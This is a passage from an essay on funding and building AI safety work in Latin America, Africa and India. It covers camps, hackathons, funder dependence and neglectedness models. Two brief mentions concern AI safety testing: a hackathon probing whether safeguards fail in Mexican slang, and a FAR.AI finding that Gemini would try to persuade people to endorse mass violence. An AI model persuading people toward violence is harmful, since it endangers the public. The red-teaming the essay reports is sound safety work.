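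The camp in South Africa cost about $2,500 per participant and came in under budget. Eight of its 24 participants applied for entry-level positions, and all eight passed the first screening. Six were building AI safety groups or similar projects, including the first such groups at two universities, and two worked on evaluations for Britain's AI safety institute through a Cape Town organisation. The number of participants who saw funding as a barrier to entering the field rose from five before the camp to ten afterwards, which suggests that they had gained a more accurate view of the field.

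BAISH's scholarship requires 20 hours a week for six months, according to its website, so a stipend of $600 a month comes to $3,600 per scholar. BAISH says it helped place at least five members, including directors, in full-time AI safety roles at organisations such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours. Members have also published work on AI debate and on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it will do. This is the strongest record of any programme in Latin America, but five placements from a community of 250 don't show how much the training contributed.

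The Cape Town fellowship accepted about one applicant in a hundred, and its fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, India and the United States. It shows that an African city can host an international programme. It also relied on mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions abroad, so it used senior researchers' time, which is scarce across the field.

ILINA, a research programme in Kenya, has given Africans a place in international discussions. One of its junior research scholars spoke on the panel in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). Cecil Abungu, the lead author of the paper on whether apparent bystanders can influence frontier AI, has also worked at ILINA. There appears to be no public evaluation of what its scholars did after the programme.

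The same is true of Nigeria. An organiser in Ibadan describes courses that introduced researchers and policymakers to alignment and catastrophic risk, most of them for the first time. The organiser thought that at most ten people were working on AI safety in Africa, but readers pointed to other groups, and the organiser agreed that more was happening than outsiders could see. There is even less evidence from India. A 2023 account praised field-builders there for using a shortage of funding to gain skills and plan ahead, but it gave no numbers, and no public evaluation of an Indian programme seems to exist.

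### Weekend contests

Hackathons, where teams complete a project in a few days, are a cheaper way to find people. Apart Research organised one for the Global South in June 2026. AI Safety México ran two venues for it, attracting 65 people at about $35 each. None of them had published AI safety research before. One of their projects tested whether models' safeguards failed in regional Mexican slang, the kind of question people in Berkeley would struggle to think of.

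The results were mixed. Four of the 19 Mexican projects ranked in the top half of all entries, and one team went on to a longer fellowship. Colombia did better, winning 4 of the 13 awards among 216 submissions, according to *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. Only Global South teams competed, so the rankings can't show how they would compare with teams in the frontier AI hubs.

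The Bogotá organiser had 179 applicants and spent $104 per participant. *Running the Bogota Hub* identifies the organiser's time as the limit, rather than talent or money. The Mexican weekend also took about three months to prepare, mostly with volunteers. So paying one good organiser for a year might do more than paying for another dozen events.

### How training can backfire

In 2023 a Brazilian who had worked on Condor Camp wrote that field-building in low- and middle-income countries could do harm in several ways. For example, trainees might join the companies making AI more powerful. The author had recently met people who had accepted the arguments for AI safety, left poor countries for fellowships abroad, and ended up working on capabilities at AI labs. Others at an effective altruism conference just wanted to build AI apps.

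These are anecdotes, and the same thing happens to people who train in California. The risk is also probably smaller than it first seems, because the companies already employ thousands of engineers and two more would speed them up very little. Two good safety researchers, however, would be a noticeable addition to a field of about a thousand. The harm could be larger if a trainee were exceptionally good, and these programmes try to find such people.

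Another risk is that the most talented people would have got opportunities abroad anyway. The Olympiad evidence is a fairly good reply to this, because half of the contestants from developing countries studied at home and many who wanted to leave couldn't afford to. When the programmes asked participants directly, 82 percent at Condor's latest Brazilian camp thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without it. In *Carreras con Impacto Outreach Results Among Latin American*, an account of a mentoring programme, 72.7 percent of those mentored said they would not have done their projects otherwise. However, people who have just enjoyed a free programme may overstate its effect, and those who would not have done the same project might still have had the same career.

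The author probably worried most that weak early efforts would discredit the subject. An official who first hears about AI safety from an unprepared student may be less willing to listen next time. The author therefore advised newcomers to start by teaching a few colleagues, get criticism from experienced people, and approach decision-makers only after building a track record. This advice is in tension with Mubarak's proposal to train policymakers, which starts with the people it would do the most harm to put off.

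The author also saw a case for moving faster, because public interest in AI had surged after ChatGPT, other groups were competing for officials' attention, and the first to arrive might set the terms of the debate. That case is stronger now that governments are writing AI laws and signing agreements. It is a reason to send well-prepared people, but not beginners, to brief officials soon.

Emigration also weakens the community that people leave. If the five people BAISH placed had all moved to London, Buenos Aires would have lost some of its few experienced organisers, possibly including directors. Remote jobs reduce this loss, and emigrants can still help from abroad. A Colombian alignment engineer at OpenAI, for example, gave the closing talk at the Bogotá hackathon by video. But Agarwal and colleagues note that only some of the top scientists who move to the US ever return. Permanent emigration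 is acceptable if a funder's goal is a better researcher in Berkeley, but probably not if the goal is a safety institute in Brasília.

### One foreign funder

Latin American safety programmes depend heavily on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Three of its grants alone total about $1.34 million, so the survey's estimate that it had given the region about $800,000 was too low. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2024) records a grant of $652,465 to that programme, after an earlier one of $301,197. Open Philanthropy also reports giving $390,155 for a research programme at the university in Mexico City that hosted the AI Futures Fellowship, though the fellowship was open to people from all over the world.

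A programme with one main funder can disappear quickly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of effective altruist money, collapsed in November 2022, outreach across Latin America was cancelled. The 2023 post gives a first-hand account of projects there slowing down or ending because organisers who help support their families can't wait several months for the next grant. Some had taken other jobs by the time the money arrived. Programmes elsewhere have the same problem. *Arkose is closing* reports that Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning professionals to AI safety, closed after applying to all the major funders in its area.

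A dominant funder can also influence what people study, even without meaning to. An organiser in *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10* had heard that another group sought Open Philanthropy's money by choosing research topics its staff liked. The claim is second-hand and comes from someone who had publicly criticised the funder, but any group with only one likely donor has a reason to guess what that donor wants.

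Distrust is harder to fix with more money. The survey argues that local institutions are reasonably wary of looking like branches of an American movement. During the scandals of 2022 and 2023, professors in Brazil, India and Mexico warned students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult. Some critics also argue that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI systems already harm. A group in São Paulo that gets all its money from California will struggle to convince these critics otherwise.

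Local partners can help even when they contribute little money. Mexican universities and a state innovation centre gave the hackathon free venues, and the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative collaborated on the fellowship there. National science councils in Latin America already pay for AI research but have no clear budget for safety. A foreign funder could offer to match a council's first safety budget for several years, so that the council and its own reviewers would choose the researchers.

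## What the next dollar buys in each place

A foreign funder that offers to match a Brazilian science council's first safety budget has to decide how much to offer. The same money could hire another researcher in London, so the funder needs to compare what the next dollar would achieve in each place. Effective altruists' standard method for such comparisons includes neglectedness, which gives supporters of the Global South their simplest argument: longtermists spend so little there that a bit more should achieve a lot.

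### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving devised the framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula with three factors:

- Importance is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources from each extra dollar.

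Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which funders have already spent $500 million in the hubs and $5 million in the South:

| | Hubs | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 100 units | 10 units |
| Percent solved by 1% more money | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Percent increase from an extra $1 million | 0.2 | 20 |
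| Good done by the extra $1 million | 1 unit | 10 units |

In this example, the South's problem is a tenth as important, but the extra million does ten times as much good there because it increases existing funding by a much larger percentage. The result depends just as heavily on the middle row. If 1 percent more money solved only 0.001 percent of the South's problem, the extra million would do 0.2 units of good there and should go to the hubs instead.

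People also mean different things by "neglected", as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out. In the formula, it means only that a problem has few resources. Others use it to mean that a problem gets fewer resources than it should. Someone who calls the Global South neglected in the second sense has already assumed that it should get more money.

80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two points represent a tenfold difference, which makes the gap between $500 million and $5 million in spending worth four points. Its staff have reasonable confidence in a ranking only if the total scores differ by four or more. The spending gap would therefore be just enough to rank the two places if importance and tractability were equal in both, but almost nobody in this dispute thinks they are.

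Some writers would give neglectedness a smaller role. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* merges it with tractability, so that a funder directly estimates how much of the problem an extra dollar would solve. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the factor too much weight. Current spending is tempting to rely on because it is usually the easiest of the three factors to look up.

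### Logarithmic returns

Current spending matters mainly because people tend to take the best opportunities first. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed that in a field with many different problems, each doubling of resources should add about the same amount of good. Going from $5 million to $10 million would then achieve about as much as going from $10 million to $20 million.

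Some evidence supports this. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve has grown roughly in a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially, as the rule predicts. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found a similar pattern in scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt calls the rule a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, meaning a good first approximation.

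In symbols, the value of the money is *a* × ln(*S*), where *S* is the amount already spent and *a* reflects how much good money can do in that place. The next dollar is then worth *a*/*S*. With $500 million in the hubs and $5 million in the South, the next dollar does more good in the South if

*a*(South) / 5 > *a*(hubs) / 500,

which means that the South's *a* only has to exceed a hundredth of the hubs'. A doubling is always worth about 0.69 × *a*, so there is a more intuitive way to put the same condition. Doubling the South's $5 million has to do at least a hundredth as much good as doubling the hubs' $500 million.

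The same formula gives the best overall split. Moving a dollar to the place where it would do more good raises the total, so the best split is the one where the next dollar does equal good in both places. That happens when the two amounts are proportional to the two values of *a*.

| South's *a*, compared with the hubs' | Where the next dollar does more good | When the two places become equal |
|---|---|---|
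| One tenth | The South, by 10 times | After $45 million more in the South |
| One twentieth | The South, by 5 times | After $20 million more in the South |
| One hundredth | Neither | They already are |
| One two-hundredth | The hubs, by 2 times | After $500 million more in the hubs |

The South's advantage from neglectedness runs out quickly. In the second row, the first dollar does five times as much good in the South as in the hubs, but the whole $20 million does only about twice as much. After that, $20 of every additional $21 should go to the hubs. If funders could divide all $505 million from scratch, the South would get about $24 million. Even a funder who fully accepts the argument from neglectedness might therefore give the South less than 5 percent of the money.

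### Where the argument fails

The South's *a* could easily be less than a hundredth of the hubs'. Doubling the South's small budget might produce some good evaluators and a few well-informed officials, while doubling the hubs' might pay for tougher outside tests of every frontier company. A funder who thinks a handful of training decisions will determine the long-run future could reasonably put the South's *a* at a thousandth of the hubs'. The next dollar would then be worth ten times as much in the hubs as in the South, despite the money already there.

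Low spending can also mean that other funders looked and found little worth doing. 80,000 Hours considers neglectedness a good sign only when others have neglected the problem for bad reasons. Longtermists can point to one such reason, which is that most donors and governments care much less about future generations than they do. That explains why the whole field is small, but not why longtermists spend so little of their own money in the South.

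The logarithmic rule is least reliable at the very start of a field, where most AI safety work in the Global South is. Cotton-Barratt thought early returns might be higher than logarithmic, and cited a study in which the number of first-rate contributors to new fields grew with the square root of all contributors. If returns followed that pattern, quadrupling the resources would double the results.

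But early returns can also be lower. *A cause can be too neglected* discusses the feeding of live rodents to pet snakes, a problem almost nobody works on. The post's author once saw that neglect as an advantage. According to the post, though, the first people to work on such a problem have to learn everything from scratch, hire beginners whom nobody can train, and persuade donors to care about something unfamiliar. A suicide hotline has none of these difficulties, because experienced people already run many of them.

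Feng describes solar power and meat substitutes as fields with S-shaped returns, where money achieves little until there is enough to build something at scale. An AI evaluation team might be similar. Suppose it needs $1 million a year for five specialists, computing power and an office. A funder who gives $100,000 to each of ten countries gets no teams, but would get one by giving the full $1 million to Kenya. A reader of *A cause can be too neglected* suggested that funders should always compare investments of a particular size, because a problem may be a poor place to spend $100,000 but a good place to spend $5 million.

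Set-up costs are not always high. A six-month stipend in Buenos Aires costs $3,600, and a language evaluator needs little more than a laptop and access to the models. An existing group can also use grants like these immediately. Larger sums would have to wait until somebody had built an organisation to spend them, and a volunteer group given ten times its usual budget might spend a year just hiring.

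The formula also cannot represent harm, because *a* × ln(*S*) always increases with *S*. Suppose a project to brief ministers has a 90 percent chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10 percent chance of doing 12 units of harm by discrediting the subject. On average it does 0.3 units of net harm, however little anyone has spent on such briefings before.

Finally, the answer depends on how the regions are defined. If nobody has spent anything on AI safety in Malawi, *S* is zero there and the next dollar is infinitely valuable, which is absurd. 80,000 Hours warns that how a problem is defined can change how pressing it looks, and that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing. Dividing the South into 130 countries would make nearly all of them look extremely neglected, but it wouldn't make any grant more effective.

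### What other funders already pay for

*S* should include everyone's spending on the problem, and longtermists are among the smaller funders of AI in poorer countries. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged at least $1 billion over two years for access to AI (The Straits Times, *Gates Foundation to spend $1.27 billion to expand AI access*; the larger figure is in Singapore dollars). Education and health get 40 percent each, agriculture gets 10 percent, and the last 10 percent is for what the foundation calls digital foundations, such as data in languages that AI tools don't yet support.

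Some of the money will stay in rich countries, because the education share includes teaching tools for American classrooms (Hindustan Times, *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*). But Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Bishop that he expected the total to grow (Bishop 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

Governments and development banks also spend money on this, but the amounts are harder to determine. In November 2023, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme on AI for development, with a focus on Africa. African governments called for a $60 billion AI fund at a summit in Kigali in 2025, but that figure is a target and doesn't measure current spending. Development banks lend for broadband, digital identity systems and hospital records, all of which may involve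 some AI, so any total for them depends on what one counts.

When assessing neglectedness, 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people trying to solve the problem in question, and treats everyone else's contribution as part of tractability. By that standard, most of the Gates money isn't spending on institutional readiness or catastrophic risk. A maths tutor in Accra, for example, doesn't help anyone detect a dangerous model. If all such funding counted, the South would no longer look neglected, because the Gates pledge alone averages $500 million a year, as much as the invented total for the hubs.

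The hubs have other funders. AI companies employ their own safety staff, and governments run institutes that test models. According to Manifund, Nvidia promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Suppose other funders spend another $500 million on the relevant problem in the hubs and another $20 million in the South. *S* is then $1 billion in the hubs and $25 million in the South, and the South's *a* has to exceed a fortieth of the hubs' instead of a hundredth.

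A longtermist grant adds the most when no other funder would have made it. The Gates Foundation probably won't pay someone to check whether a frontier model gives dangerous biological advice in Bengali, or teach a Brazilian diplomat how to verify a limit on computing power. Almost all longtermist money spent on those things would therefore fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

Disease detection is a harder case. The Straits Times reports that the Gates Foundation has supported the Asia Pathogen Genomics Initiative, which works in 15 countries and has an AI program for spotting new disease threats early. If a longtermist pays $2 million for a laboratory that the foundation would have funded anyway, the foundation has $2 million more for farming advice. That may be an excellent use of the money, but the longtermist has in effect funded farming advice rather than disease detection.

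Governments can respond in the same way. A finance ministry that learns a foreign donor will pay for its cybersecurity team may spend its own money elsewhere. In health, though, the more common problem now is that governments have already cut funding. Suzman told Bishop that savings from AI could not make up for the billions governments had cut. A longtermist grant for disease surveillance might only replace lost public money, but it still buys an earlier warning if nobody else was going to replace that money.

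Small grants can also change how larger funders spend. The 10 percent that the foundation allots to digital foundations comes to $100 million over two years, and the people who collect speech and text in neglected languages could also test models' safeguards in those languages. If the foundation agreed, a $200,000 grant to add these tests might achieve more than a separate $2 million programme.

### Grantmakers' time

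Longtermist grantmakers are short of time, and allocating the next dollar takes some of it. Writers on the EA Forum often repeat that only 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate AI safety grants. Julian Hazell made this estimate in March 2026, just after leaving Coefficient's AI governance team. He spent about 20 minutes on it and had low confidence in it. It covers only people who investigate and recommend grants, measured in full-time equivalents. He got 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles. At least two later essays gave the lower range without mentioning any of these qualifications.

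The lower range may already be out of date. Manifund lists 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams alone in November 2026, though not all of them investigate grants. Manifund's staff estimates for all thirteen funders add up to about 140, including some operations and communications staff. Staff counts can also easily miss part-time evaluators. Twelve people recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, and about 40 others each had $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants they could approve themselves.

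People disagree about whether grantmakers are the bottleneck. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* divided roughly 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 each, which didn't seem to the commenter like many to keep track of. A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that the existing workforce was the wrong comparison, because much of the job is bringing new people in. The commenter was not convinced, and thought some grantmakers should perhaps do the work themselves if so much money was available.

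Another commenter pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's part-timers investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars, and argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or the fund is wasting money. Muehlhauser replied that such funds mostly respond to applications, while his team increasingly looks for gaps and recruits founders to fill them, which takes far longer. He also said he sometimes knew things about grantees that made him doubt the fund's choices.

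Coefficient Giving has since sped up its grantmaking. Most grants now need approval from only one person besides the investigator, and it approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. In September it still described staff time as the main limit on its work, and it says it will keep refusing some good proposals to concentrate on its biggest bets. Yet its careers page listed no open jobs in mid-October. Muehlhauser had explained in May that experienced managers are also scarce, which limits how many beginners his team can take on.

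This scarcity is a serious problem for small grants in unfamiliar places. A grantmaker who moves $30 million a year over about 220 working days moves roughly $136,000 a day, so a $50,000 grant in Nairobi that takes three days to check delays about $400,000 of other grants. The real cost is lower because the delayed money isn't lost and the last few grants of the year are probably worse than average, but the grantmaker's time can still be worth more than the grant.

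A funder can avoid much of this by delegating. In September Coefficient handed its career transition grants to BlueDot, along with money to run them. It could give a group in Nairobi or São Paulo a similar budget. Someone who knows the Kenyan civil service well but would never have moved to Berkeley to make grants adds to the world's supply of grantmakers, so hiring them takes no grantmaking time away from the hubs. Somebody at the head office would have to choose and supervise the local grantmaker, but would make one decision instead of fifty.

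### Whether the South dilutes the effort

The case against spending in the South was stronger when AI safety had little money. Donors gave about $9 million to the field in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, so a $1 million programme in India would have taken about 11% of the total. Manifund now expects thirteen funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and the same programme would take about 0.05% of that.

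Under the logarithmic model, the value of the next dollar in the hubs halves each time spending there doubles. Once the hubs' spending grows from $500 million to $1 billion, with the South's still at $5 million, the next dollar is worth more in the South if the South's *a* exceeds just 1/200 of the hubs'. More spending in the hubs therefore weakens the objection, provided that *a* stays the same.

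The value of *a* may change over time. AI is much more dangerous than it was in 2017, and there are more researchers, companies and regulators to fund. Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, yet it thought the good done per dollar had hardly changed. If *a* had been constant, the model would predict a fall of about 70 percent. The team was judging its own grants, but this is still evidence that the hubs had not run out of good uses for money.

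Small grants near the frontier can also look very promising. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five, ranging from $63,000 to $500,000. The largest went to FAR.AI, which had shown that Google's Gemini would try to persuade people to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI told Google, the company cut Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for further tests for the European Union's AI regulator. The smallest grant pays for a public dashboard that lets officials compare test results from different laboratories.

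Those are the funder's own descriptions, and the change to Gemini came before the grant. But a project in Nairobi has to beat a hub grant of this kind, which is much harder than beating the average dollar already spent in San Francisco.

*Far-off funders and effective global philanthropy* cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation could soon add $37 billion a year to philanthropy of all kinds. The paper expresses doubt that all of it will go to good causes, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. If even a few percent did, the hubs would have trouble hiring fast enough to spend it.

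That would be a reason to prepare groups in the South now. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. It was describing the whole field, but the argument applies at least as well to a five-person group in Buenos Aires. A group that gets $200,000 this year might be able to use $2 million in 2028. The risk is that the new money never arrives and the group has grown for nothing.

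More money mostly resolves the objection that funding work in the Global South takes dollars away from the hubs. It does much less to resolve the objection that this work takes attention away from them, because a funder with plenty of money but only three grantmakers could still reasonably refuse to consider a proposal from Lagos.

### Dividing a budget

The simplest rule is to estimate what the next dollar would do in each place and give everything to the best one. This suits small donors, because $10,000 barely changes the value of the next dollar anywhere. A large funder would have to keep updating the estimates as it gave, since in the earlier example $20 million was enough to eliminate the South's fivefold advantage.

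This rule relies on very poor estimates. The option that looks best is often the one whose value the funder has overestimated most. If one grantmaker guesses that the South's *a* is a fiftieth of the hubs' and a colleague guesses a two-hundredth, one will send all the money to the hubs and the other will send it all to the South, though neither has much evidence. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the 10,000-fold differences between some problems that its own scores imply.

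A funder who is unsure could instead split the money across worldviews, an approach Open Philanthropy used for years and called "worldview diversification". Suppose a foundation with $100 million gives 80 percent credence to the view that control of frontier AI is nearly all that matters, and 20 percent to the view that resilience everywhere matters too. It would put $80 million in the hubs and $20 million in the South, and spend each share on whatever looked best under the corresponding view.

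This protects the foundation from being completely wrong, but credence in a view is a bad measure of how much money can be spent well on it. If the South's *a* were a hundredth of the hubs', the logarithmic model would give it about $1 million of the $100 million, not $20 million. A single funder may also not need to split its money. 80,000 Hours recommends that people working together spread out over several problems, but each donor should look at where the others already give and help move the total toward the right split. If twelve funders have overlooked the South, the thirteenth might do best to give all its money there.

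Small trials in the South can be worth funding even when the hubs look better on average. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in the hubs, while a dollar in the South has a 10 percent chance of doing 5 units and a 90 percent chance of doing 0.2, which averages 0.68. Without more information, a funder with $50 million should spend it all in the hubs and expect 50 million units. But if a $1 million trial in the South revealed which case was true, the funder could put the other $49 million wherever it would do more good, and the expected total would rise to about 69 million units.

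This works only if the funder can learn something about the long-run future from the trial, which isn't possible with most trials. A funder can count how many people finish a course in Lagos, but can't observe a catastrophe that they prevented. Some intermediate results are much more informative, such as whether AI companies fixed the flaws that a team in Dhaka reported, or whether a health ministry announced an outbreak sooner. The funder also learns nothing useful if it would keep funding the hubs whatever happened in Dhaka. If AI changes the world suddenly, there may be no time to use the results.

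A trial like this doesn't need much money. Manifund's new grantmaking.ai scheme gave away $1 million in its first round, which closed in July 2026. Manifund reports that the round funded 33 of 581 applications, at about $30,000 each. A similar round for the Global South would cost 0.05% of this year's expected giving, though reviewing the applications would also take time.

The remaining option is to let people with local knowledge choose the grants. *Far-off funders* is by someone who spent two years making global development grants as a "smart generalist", funding projects in many countries based on desk research and a few interviews, and who concluded that other people would have done the job better. Someone who has worked in healthcare in Ghana makes better assumptions about a Ghanaian health project and knows of good organisations that a funder in California has never heard of. The essay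 suggests giving such people their own grantmaking budgets, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its 40 fast grantmakers.

The essay admits that it has no empirical evidence for this, and that the Gates Foundation has achieved a lot from Seattle with the help of many offices abroad. The essay is also about global development, where a local expert can usually tell whether a project worked. A longtermist grant also needs another kind of judgement. A doctor in Accra would know much better than anyone in San Francisco whether a disease laboratory will still be running in five years, but might have no view on whether it lowers the risk of extinction, and might reasonably prefer to spend the money on malaria. The funder could leave the first question to the doctor and answer the second itself, but then every grant would take two people's time.
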